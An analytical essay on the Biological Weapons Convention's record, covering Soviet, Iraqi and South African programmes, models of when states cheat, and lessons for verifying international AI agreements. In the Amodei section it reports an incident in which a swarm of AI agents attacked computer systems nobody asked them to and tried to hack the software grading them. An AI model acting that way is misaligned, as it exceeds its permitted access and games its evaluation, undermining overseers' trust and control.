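South Africa joined the BWC in 1975. From 1981 its armed forces ran a secret programme called Project Coast, which lasted in some form until the mid-1990s. A military doctor, Wouter Basson, led the programme, which worked through front companies. It was far smaller than Biopreparat and better suited to covert killing than to war. After apartheid ended, a court tried Basson on charges that included murder and acquitted him in 2002.

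Iraq's case is less simple in law. It signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. It did most of its weapons work between those dates, when it was not yet bound by the full ban but had a duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Iraq maintained that it ended the programme in 1991, but many analysts believe that it continued until at least 1996, according to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*. If so, the last five years of the programme violated the full ban.

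Iraq also allows a comparison between two kinds of weapon held by the same government. In April 1990 Saddam Hussein boasted of his chemical weapons and threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq. No treaty then in force prohibited owning chemical weapons. He made no such boast about biological weapons, and Iraq admitted to an offensive programme only in 1995, under pressure from United Nations inspectors. The ban did not stop him from building biological weapons, but it may explain why he did not boast about them. However, they were also less advanced than his chemical weapons that spring, so he had less to boast about.

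Both governments had strong reasons to want unusual weapons and little reputation left to lose. Iraq fought Iran for most of the 1980s, and South Africa was fighting in Angola and already under sanctions for apartheid. Under the sceptics' inequality, a state cheats if its gain G exceeds p × C, where p is the chance of exposure and C is the harm exposure would do to the state. For both governments, G was high and C was lower than for most states. The norm argument predicts that few states will be in this position, not that those few will comply.

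### Current allegations

The U.S. State Department's findings for 2024 are stronger for some countries than for others. The department defines a programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire, develop, produce or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons.

- **Russia** is in violation and has an offensive programme, which the department says Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" from the Soviet Union. It points to the continuing renovation of the military virology institute at Zagorsk, now Sergiyev Posad, and to Russia's failure to mention its military sites in the yearly data exchange.
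- **North Korea** is in violation and has a dedicated national programme. It joined the treaty in 1987, reported in 1990 that it had nothing to declare and has reported nothing since.
- **China** had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, in the department's assessment, and has never disclosed it. The department cannot tell whether China eliminated it, and it is also concerned about Chinese military research on toxins.
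- **Iran** has not given up the intention of doing offensive research, according to the department, which does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open.

If the finding on China is right, China broke the treaty for several years after joining in 1984. It has been more open about chemical weapons. It declared a small former programme in 1997, and inspectors had made more than 500 visits by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

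The American government was already accusing Russia of maintaining an offensive programme in 2005, according to Arms Control Today (2005). It cited Russia's refusal to provide information and the former Soviet weapons officials who still held influential posts. Much of the public case was, and still is, inferred from Russia's secrecy, though the government says it may provide more information at a higher classification. The evidence on North Korea is even thinner. The Stimson Center found "a high degree of uncertainty" about what the North Korean programme consists of, and noted that the American and South Korean governments' public assessments were inconsistent with one another.

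Allegations can also be scaled back, as the United States did in 2004 with an earlier claim about Cuban weapons work after a stricter review. Even a confirmed programme may achieve little. *The Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (Zanders, 2000) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. The cult was certainly trying to develop biological agents but never became able to spread them on a large scale.

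Counts of programmes can also miss small breaches. According to Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, European governments reported at the Munich Security Conference that someone had used epibatidine, a nerve toxin originally found in poison dart frogs. The BWC covers toxins, and a state can poison a single person without anything that would count as a weapons programme.

Although Russia is on the American list, defenders of the treaty find the list fairly encouraging about the other parties. Half a century after the ban took effect, the United States, which publishes more detailed accusations than any other government, names two violators among nearly 190 parties.

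### How a ban could restrain a state that nobody is watching

A norm needs some way of acting on people who expect to escape detection, and defenders of the BWC can point to several.

The treaty made closed programmes hard to reopen. It cannot have caused the American closure, which came first, but a later president could have reversed Nixon's decision with another announcement. After ratification, a president who wanted the weapons back would have had to leave the treaty publicly or break it secretly, which would have required officials, scientists and members of Congress willing to keep the secret. The same is true of other countries. According to Bertherat and colleagues, most of those that once had programmes had abandoned them by the time they joined.

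The ban applies to individuals as well as governments. Article IV requires each party to prohibit the banned activities on its own territory. Under Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974, anyone who develops or makes the weapons can go to prison for life. A scientist or company director asked to help therefore has a personal reason to refuse, besides any moral objection. This deterrent works best where courts are independent. In Russia, criminal law protects the secrets of the old Soviet programme.

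Export controls make a programme slower and more expensive even if nobody discovers it. Laboratories could once obtain dangerous cultures from public collections with little scrutiny, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes, but access is now tightly restricted and some countries need individual licences to import dual-use equipment. The Australia Group, an informal body, promotes common practices for these controls. They can matter even to a large economy. The U.S. State Department thinks China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. In 2024 the United States also imposed sanctions on three organisations and two people who had bought supplies for Russian military institutes.

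Finally, a state caught with biological weapons loses prestige. This can be serious for a country that wants investment, allies or a seat on international bodies, but it depends mostly on exposure and so belongs in C. A cheater bears the other burdens from the first day.

### Adding the hidden costs to the inequality

Those costs can have their own term, N: what a state loses by cheating even if nobody ever finds out. It includes the price of secrecy, the equipment that suppliers will not sell, the scientists who refuse and the unease of officials who think the work is wrong. A state now cheats when

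**G > p × C + N**

With the invented values p = 0.1 and C = 40, the expected loss from exposure is 4. A state with G = 2 complies whatever N is, while a state with G = 10 cheats unless N is more than 6.

The extra term further weakens the sceptics' claim that an unverified promise binds only states that would have abstained anyway, because a state whose G is smaller than N will abstain even if it is certain to escape detection.

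The same treaty can restrain some states but not others. Suppose, for example, that ten states value the weapon at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 10, again with p = 0.1 and C = 40.

| Invented case | A state builds if G is above | States that build |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | 10 |
| Treaty, N = 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Treaty, N = 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Treaty, N = 7 | 11 | 0 |

In the third case, the treaty restrains nine states but not the tenth, which wants the weapon most. Someone who looked only at the tenth state would conclude that the treaty was worthless.

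Sceptics can reasonably reply that N varies by country. The Soviet Union could lower it because it made much of what it needed at home, limited what its scientists knew about the programme and could punish those who talked. A democracy with a free press and independent courts would find each of these steps harder. If N is highest in open societies, the norm restrains them most, which is close to what American conservatives had complained about since the early 1980s.

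Defenders can answer that the ban lowers a state's G by restraining its rivals. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that suspicion of other countries' capabilities and intentions can itself drive an arms race. If so, each state that abstains makes the weapon less attractive to its neighbours. Suppose a state's G is 3 when its rivals abstain and 6 when one of them builds. If the threshold for cheating is 4, the state complies as long as its rivals do. Spring argued the reverse, that a cheater gains more when everyone else has disarmed. Both effects could be real, and the historical record is too thin to show which is larger, though Soviet disbelief in Nixon's announcement fits the arms race argument better.

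### The possibility that most states never wanted the weapons

In the third case, the treaty restrains nine of the ten states and one builds the weapon anyway. If those nine had valued the weapon at zero from the start, there would also be a single violator among many members, but the treaty would have done nothing, because only one state would have built the weapon without it.

Low demand for biological weapons is a serious explanation for other states' restraint. Biological weapons have rarely been used in war. Carus's slides for the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction list covert German use in the First World War, substantial Japanese attacks on China and some clandestine use against Germany in the Second, and very little since. The doubts that Nixon's advisers and the Soviet command had about the weapons also suggest low demand. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*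 calls the Protocol "only a qualified success" and suggests that deterrence, technical limits and the awkward nature of the weapons may account for the absence of mass use. In the NTI collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that enhanced pathogens capable of causing a pandemic are so hard to control that they have no use as weapons.

The finding that most countries had dropped their programmes by the time they joined also fits this explanation. Governments are most willing to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do, so a long list of compliant members may reflect which countries chose to join rather than the ban's effect on them.

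On the other side, 23 countries may have had biological weapons programmes at some point, which suggests that many governments have wanted these weapons. Yassif, Korol and Kane list reasons why a government might want them today, including attacks it could plausibly deny and a deterrent cheaper than nuclear weapons. They also think tension between the great powers could strengthen those incentives.

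Low demand for biological weapons may itself be an effect of the norm against them. The blogger eukaryote, in *the germy paradox*, a series on why biological weapons are so rare, observes that a weapon's perceived benefits and drawbacks matter more than the real ones, and that neither academics nor military decision-makers seem to have examined the real ones in much detail. If that is right, most governments hardly considered whether germ weapons would be useful, perhaps because the weapons were repugnant or because proposing something illegal is bad for an officer's career. Michelle Bentley, in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, similarly argues that policymakers have neglected the taboo against the weapons. But if low demand counts as an effect of the norm, no amount of indifference to the weapons could count as evidence against the argument. The ban's defenders would then be reasoning in a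 circle, as sceptics do when they infer a weapon's value from the decision to cheat.

The most useful evidence for separating the two explanations would come from the files of the three countries that Carus believes considered a programme and did not pursue it. If generals asked for the weapons and lawyers or diplomats stopped them because of the treaty, the norm had an effect. If the generals themselves lost interest, demand was low. If the discussions took place before 1972, the BWC cannot be the reason these countries held back, although an older revulsion against germ warfare could be.

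The timing of programme closures would also help show whether the treaty changed behaviour. If it did, some governments should have closed their programmes because they were about to join, while they still thought the weapons useful. Countries outside the treaty should also be more likely to have programmes than similar countries inside it, though with 189 parties there are few left to compare. Nathan Paxton, an editor of the NTI collection, writes that specialists still lack a well-grounded understanding of why states do or do not pursue these weapons.

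Genetic engineering raised the apparent value of biological weapons in the early 1970s, and the Soviet Union responded by expanding its programme. Biotechnology has since become much more powerful and widespread. If the weapons now look more useful and most states still do not build them, low demand explains their restraint less well, which strengthens the case that the norm is holding them back. But without inspections, outsiders cannot be sure that those states are abstaining.

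## How both readings are used in the debate over AI agreements

Campaigners for an international agreement on AI had to contend with the BWC's mixed record in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross but left the choice of limits to them. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, the call's examples included keeping AI away from nuclear launches and banning systems that humans cannot shut down.

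### The Red Lines exchange

The questions and answers published with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* address the objection that such an agreement is impossible. They cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the BWC, both agreed between Cold War rivals, as evidence that governments can work together even when they deeply distrust each other.

A reader of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, welcomed the project but advised against using the BWC as a positive example. The reader quoted a blog post about verification, according to which the treaty had no inspections, and Soviet officials lied about having a programme and massively expanded it straight after signing.

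Most of that account is accurate. It says Washington did not insist on inspections because officials expected the Soviets to object and did not much fear a Soviet germ attack, which is close to what Kissinger told Nixon in 1971. The blogger also quoted Nixon privately calling the BWC a "jackass treaty". The post may be wrong about the timing, since Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to about three months before the signing. If so, the BWC is an even worse example of cooperation, because the Soviet Union signed a ban it had already decided to break.

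The post's more important claim for AI comes from some former Soviet biologists, who later told researchers that intelligence officers had suggested the Americans were probably cheating too, because a treaty without verification would otherwise have no point. If Soviet leaders thought the same way, the lack of inspections not only made cheating safe but also gave them a reason to cheat, because it made American restraint hard to believe. But this is second-hand testimony from scientists who did not make the decision, and it is a convenient excuse for the breach.

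One of the organisers replied that the team knew about the problem, which was why the call mentioned enforcement and verification. They thought an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect companies, would already help a great deal, and offered to look into adding a caveat. Gizmodo listed "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" as one of the call's three pillars.

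The organisers and the reader therefore agreed about what an AI treaty should contain. The organisers had cited the BWC to show that rivals will sign an agreement, and the reader answered that signing is not enough. But the BWC was relatively easy to sign partly because it had no inspections, which Britain and the United States had their own reasons not to want. It is therefore weak evidence that rivals would accept the kind of treaty the call proposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence because it has inspections. However, these fall mainly on states that gave up nuclear weapons and much less on the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, whereas under an AI agreement the countries leading in AI would have to be inspected.

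### The BWC as a case study for AI

The clearest sceptical reading is in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports, and the BWC. For each, they describe its purpose, powers and governance and one case of non-compliance, which for the BWC is the Soviet programme. They write that the violation went undetected under the treaty until defectors exposed it, which points to weaknesses in relying on states to report on themselves. Their first lesson for AI is that verification is essential and that the lack of it has undermined the BWC.

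Their other cases support this lesson less well than it suggests. Iran hid nuclear work from the atomic energy agency until an Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002. Syria used chemical weapons despite belonging to a treaty with inspectors. The comparison does suggest that inspections help after cheating has occurred, but it cannot show that they prevent it, because all five arrangements had trouble with compliance. After the opposition group's disclosure, inspectors went to Iran and found a violation, the agency reported it to the Security Council, and sanctions and eventually a deal followed. The BWC gave nobody the power to send inspectors.

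New START is a small piece of evidence for the other side. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, but both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads and delivery systems. Wasil and colleagues note that compliance became harder to confirm without inspections. For a time, the two largest nuclear powers restrained themselves almost without verification, although they could still watch each other's missiles by satellite.

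Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead uses the BWC to study how treaties end. It is one of eight cases in a survey of termination clauses that also covers the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of the eight contains conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit rules are for states that want to leave early. Finke's own example is an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the compute, or computing capacity, used to train a model. He recommends that the cap run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing it. He also recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a data centre of the relevant size.

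Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, which is one reason to include an exit clause. The Soviet case shows the limits of such a clause. The BWC let the Soviet Union leave, but leaving would have revealed its intentions, while staying in and cheating kept them secret. An exit clause helps with states that change their minds and are willing to do so openly, but the Soviet Union had probably decided to cheat before it joined.

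Finke also assumes that the parties could not shut down each other's AI development and would face only minor material penalties. The loss from being caught, C in the sceptics' inequality, would then be mostly damage to the violator's reputation, and avoiding that damage would be the main reason to comply. Supporters of the BWC also rely on reputational damage, but it could more easily outweigh the gain from breaking that treaty, because American officials doubted that germ weapons were of much use. Hardly anyone who proposes to limit frontier AI doubts its usefulness.

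In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, James Lewis discusses proposals to stop people from using AI to design germ weapons. He doubts that governments are ready for any such agreement. He sets three conditions for a deal: the parties must share a sense of the danger, agree that it needs action, and not be too numerous. In his view, China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and China might negotiate mainly to slow the Americans down. Lewis mentions Russia's germ weapons stockpiles, but his argument does not depend on them. He treats the BWC as one of the existing agreements that governments may need to supplement.

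Nuclear history shows another way to respond when states cannot agree on inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts with the test ban talks of 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which needed intrusive checks. The BWC's negotiators instead kept the whole ban and went without the checks. The 1963 treaty was narrower, but neither side had to take the other's word about the tests it covered. Daley does not expect monitoring to create an interest in restraint where there is none. He applies his lessons to a modest AI agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without capping them.

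### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

The most detailed recent proposal from an AI company came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that two things had persuaded him that the industry should slow down. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training.

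Amodei's first step is for each frontier company to take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with continuing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. He calls this the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would sometimes need government help to overcome legal obstacles. In the third, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

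Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, as the precedent for embedded evaluators. His plan would put checks in place before the agreements that rely on them, whereas the BWC's negotiators agreed on a ban that had none.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned part of the plan into an outline for American legislation. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over all the work of improving AI, and pacing more generally. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House had backed similar steps in an accord on superintelligence and set up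 a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

The hotline resembles the data exchanges that BWC members began in 1986. Each government decides what to report, so the other learns about an accident only if the first admits it. Such reports can still be useful when both governments want to prevent an accident from spreading, but they would not expose a secret programme.

### Whether one side's slowdown is pointless

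The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China would carry on. Under an unverified agreement, it might do so secretly, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, while its rivals kept their word. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why slowing down unilaterally does not work, then surveys ways the two countries might check on each other. Amodei partly accepts the objection. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if they slow down more than that, those projects could pull ahead and China could come to dominate democracies militarily.

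Amodei hopes that slowing down might allow an extra year or two for research on making AI safe, but Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months, which would leave less time than that. If American companies reached a given level of capability eight months later than planned, and Chinese companies kept to their schedule, the Chinese companies would reach it first.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, meaning to train their own models on, and less advanced algorithms to steal. Suppose that for each month the Americans delay, Chinese companies lose a fraction s of a month. The Americans then stay ahead as long as their delay in months, T, satisfies

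**T < 7 ÷ (1 − s)**

| Invented value of s | Longest delay that keeps the lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months |
| 0.25 | about 9 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months |
| 0.7 | about 23 months |

To gain the full two years, Chinese progress would have to depend on American progress to a degree of about 0.7. Reuters found no agreement on how large this dependence is (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). One unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Amodei also asked Washington to widen the lead directly by not selling China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and by cracking down on smuggling (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

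The calculation assumes that the Americans know how far ahead they are. If China were hiding a stronger model, the real lead might be three months rather than seven, and a six-month delay that looked safe would erase it. The Soviet programme makes this worry reasonable, since Western governments had poor intelligence about it for years.

Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains what a Chinese lead would mean. A country can be ahead on one test of AI models and behind in factories, energy or robotics, and its lead on the test may disappear when the next model is released. A large American lead could also provoke China to act before the gap became permanent. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a small Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. The argument about germ weapons depended on a similar question,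 whether Soviet weapons put the United States in much danger if it had none of its own.

Other writers think the United States and China could both gain from mutual restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that it is the rational choice for each country. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to use the threat of "throttling" to bargain for a mutual one. Daley sees a similar problem with the country in the lead, which has little reason to accept monitoring if it believes that a big enough lead would be decisive and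 lasting.

China's foreign ministry called the warning about Chinese AI in Amodei's first essay "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). That is unsurprising, since he proposed both eventual coordination with China and tighter restrictions on its chips in the same essay. The restrictions make an American slowdown safer in the meantime, but they may also make China less willing to join in.

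If China stays out, an agreement among democracies could still slow the companies that now lead the field. It could also establish a norm, as supporters of the BWC say that treaty did. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools for pacing. Such employees might refuse to work on a project that broke an agreement, or might report it, which would raise N, the loss a cheater suffers even if nobody catches it. But N is probably lower in China, where engineers would take a greater risk by speaking out. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* responds to Amodei's earlier proposals by arguing that if the risks are as great as he describes, governance cannot be limited to one coalition. It recommends, among other measures, a United Nations process on verification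 that draws on experience from arms control.

### How far outsiders can check current commitments

Existing AI commitments and proposals differ greatly in how much an outsider could check. The table lists them from least to most checkable.

| Commitment | What it involves | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | Proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Nothing yet, because the companies have not agreed on any limits |
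| Company pledges | Each company's own rules for restricting or stopping development | The published rules and released models, but not most internal work |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Whatever tests and alerts the signatories allow |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuing, employee-like access for outside experts | Safety practices, incidents and training inside the company |

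Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability on 30 November 2026. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If companies agreed on limits, they would still need a measure that outsiders could trust, and Anthropic has objected that the one OpenAI suggested is easy to game.

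Company pledges can be specific. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes an OpenAI rule that if a model reaches a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the company decides whether a model has reached that level, usually before anyone outside the company has seen it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

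Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits. As a result, outside testers might learn a good deal about a model and still be unable to say that its maker had broken the agreement. The BWC had the opposite weakness, because its ban was absolute but nobody had the right to check compliance.

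Embedded evaluators come closest to inspectors, and the Soviet programme suggests that they could expose a breach but that a company might also hide one from them. Pasechnik and Alibek, the insiders who exposed Biopreparat, both held senior positions there, but even they were not cleared to know the military's plans. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access might therefore miss a project that a company kept to a small group. Access at the level of a senior manager would be a much better safeguard.

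A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, as Russia did with American inspectors, unless the law requires it to keep them. Amodei's November proposals would impose that requirement on American companies. In the inequality, evaluators raise p, the chance that others discover a breach, and a government with the power to block training raises C. Neither would apply to a laboratory in China unless Beijing agreed to similar measures, and until then Washington would have to rely on national intelligence, as it did with Biopreparat.

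## Why Soviet leaders broke the treaty

Soviet leaders may have wanted biological weapons for reasons that had little to do with the treaty. If so, better checks might only have led them to hide the programme more carefully or refuse to sign. People who apply the Soviet case to AI usually assume instead that Moscow cheated because nobody could catch it, in which case a treaty with inspections might have prevented the breach.

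The papers recording the decision are still secret. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published internal Soviet documents, but they come from the Gorbachev years. Zilinskas's 2016 study is the fullest reconstruction of the decision. He drew on interviews with Biopreparat scientists, who were not cleared to know why the leadership had acted, and on others' research into how the Soviet military chose its weapons. Much of his account is therefore inference about what officials probably knew, wanted and said to one another.

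### An unproductive programme and an ambitious biologist

By the late 1960s the old programme was producing little, and Domaradskij recalled that the military command considered closing it. None of the ministries that built Soviet weapons worked in modern biology, so no large industry had a stake in keeping the programme.

A top-secret decree of 17 August 1967 fits this picture badly. Zilinskas quotes a description of it from *Polyakov's Run*, by the historian and former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff (2000). The decree reviewed the evidence for a large American chemical and biological programme and called for Soviet preparations to match. Zilinskas cites it in support of his account of stagnation, but it suggests that political leaders wanted more of these weapons two years before Nixon's announcement. Garthoff could not obtain the decree and found only a reference to it in the index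 of closed Central Committee files, so it is hard to say how much of it concerned biological rather than chemical weapons.

Yuri Ovchinnikov gave the programme a new purpose. He was a chemist in his mid-thirties who had risen unusually fast in the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party, and in the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He probably learned from his many contacts in the West that biologists there were close to moving genes between organisms. Few Soviet biologists could follow this work, because Lysenko's doctrine had kept genetics out of their training.

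Catching up would be expensive, and Ovchinnikov apparently concluded that the leadership would pay only for weapons. A former Biopreparat scientist remembered him saying that the Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, though a similar remark about vaccines and viruses appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1984. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov modeled his memorandum to the party leadership on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons, and asked for the same kind of long commitment and lavish funding. Pasechnik knew the memorandum only by hearsay.

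In lecture slides for the University of Maryland, Leitenberg (2013) names three other scientists behind the memorandum and calls the motive "parochial", a competition for money to do molecular genetics. Carus (2014), reviewing the standard history of the programme, also describes enterprising biologists who used the military's interest as leverage. Several former weapons scientists told interviewers that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons.

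Ovchinnikov's influence on Soviet leaders is one of the better supported parts of the story. In 1985 he told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that Brezhnev had personally backed his plan to modernise Soviet biology, although he spoke only of medicine and agriculture. In 2013 the director of Ovchinnikov's old institute credited him with persuading the country's leaders to adopt what the director called biosecurity programmes, and listed three decrees that followed, from 1973, 1981 and 1985. Neither man mentioned an offensive programme.

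### A general's advocacy and a Politburo that stayed out of it

Ovchinnikov also needed the support of the General Staff, which decided what weapons the armed forces would have. His ally there was General Smirnov, the programme's head, who had been Stalin's minister of health. Domaradskij called Smirnov "our apologist for biological warfare".

Smirnov's opponents in the Ministry of Defence complained that the programme was not solving problems, and Nixon's announcement may have strengthened their case. After the advent of genetic engineering, Smirnov could reply that the new weapons would be much better than the old ones, and that the Americans were probably building them already.

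Zilinskas thinks American publications helped Smirnov make this case. In November 1970 a US Army journal printed an article about hypothetical weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. A Soviet military journal would hardly have published such an article without official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same was true of American journals. Zilinskas writes that the article had "undoubtedly" reached Smirnov, but offers no evidence. He says the same of a second article, published in 1977, too late to have influenced a decision made by 1971.

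The Politburo seems to have left the matter largely to the military. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff planner, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and trembled when he had to make a decision about nuclear weapons during an exercise. Brezhnev let the minister of defence decide what the forces needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, a Soviet analyst, said the General Staff also defined the threats the weapons were meant to counter. The General Staff could therefore describe an American threat and then ask for the means to counter it, and no one was in a position to object.

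These interviews are good evidence about Soviet missiles, but Zilinskas has to assume that germ weapons followed the same pattern. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the material concerns nuclear weapons, and the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two volumes. He is also inconsistent about who decided, inferring at one point that the Politburo delegated the question to the General Staff and later writing that the Politburo itself decided. Both could be true if the General Staff made the choice and the political leadership approved it. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* describes a secret 1971 joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, which would have been the approval.

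Zilinskas also conjectures that Brezhnev had a political reason to agree. Brezhnev was improving relations with the United States over the objections of some colleagues, and a large new weapons programme would have reassured them. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would continue "massive military programs" while it took Western credits and technology.

On this account, the gains and losses from cheating fell on different people. Ovchinnikov would get laboratories and Smirnov would keep his directorate, while exposure would mostly embarrass Soviet diplomats. C, the harm from exposure in the sceptics' inequality, may therefore have been close to zero for the two men who pushed hardest for the programme. The inequality leaves this out because it treats the state as a single decision-maker.

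### Six factors behind the decision

Zilinskas concludes that six factors led to the decision, which he dates to between 1969 and 1971:

1. The existing programme gave supporters of genetic engineering an institution from which to argue for a larger one.
2. The Soviet Union had a big civilian microbiological industry that could provide cover.
3. Influential biologists persuaded Politburo members, including Brezhnev, that the country needed the new techniques to match American weapons work.
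4. The military was inclined to acquire whatever technology the West developed, and it had plenty of money.
5. The General Staff thought the weapons might be decisive in the wars it foresaw with the United States and China.
6. The programme could very probably be kept secret.

Only the sixth reason directly concerns verification. The second helps explain why secrecy was feasible, and the third rests partly on a belief about the Americans that inspections might have corrected. The others would have been much the same under any treaty.

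Secrecy would have been useful even without the BWC, because an enemy cannot prepare for a weapon it does not know about. Smithson reports that Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, described biological weapons as a surprise advantage that cost a tiny fraction of what other weapons did. However, a hidden arsenal could not deter anyone.

How much the treaty's lack of inspections mattered depends on when the leadership decided. If it decided by 1969 or 1970, it did so before the treaty's terms were settled, although the British draft already lacked routine inspections. If the Central Committee gave its approval at the end of 1971, as Leitenberg believes, the final text was already public, and Soviet officials could see that nobody would have a right to visit their laboratories. The later date makes it more likely that they took this into account. Even so, the lack of inspections would explain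 why they thought they could get away with having the weapons, but not why they wanted them. The University of Maryland slides draw a similarly limited lesson, that without verification a state "can decide to, and is able to, cheat".

If the treaty had included inspections, the Soviet Union might have stayed out. American officials expected Moscow to refuse on-site checks, and the first five factors would still have favoured the programme. The Soviet Union might well have built just as many weapons without breaching the treaty.

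### The wars the planners had in mind

The fifth factor is especially hard to confirm, because no one outside the Russian military knows what the weapons were for. Soviet planners regularly assessed what they called the correlation of forces, meaning their country's military, economic and political strength compared with that of its rivals. In the early 1970s they thought it heavily favoured the United States. They also worried about China, which had fought the Soviet Union on their shared border in 1969. Danilevich said the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West.

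The General Staff distinguished five kinds of war, from an all-out nuclear exchange to a local conflict with ordinary weapons. The scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed, who knew of the plans only second-hand, suggested three main uses:

- After a nuclear exchange, biological weapons might make it harder for the enemy's survivors to recover, partly by damaging agriculture.
- In a war with limited use of nuclear weapons, they might disable bases and ports behind the front.
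- In a war with China, they might offset its much larger population. Many of the scientists thought China was the intended target.

The first idea fits poorly with the arsenal's short range. Carus finds it hard to believe that such a huge programme had such limited military capabilities, and suspects that the standard history is incomplete. The closed military archives may contain records of weapons and plans that no outsider knows about.

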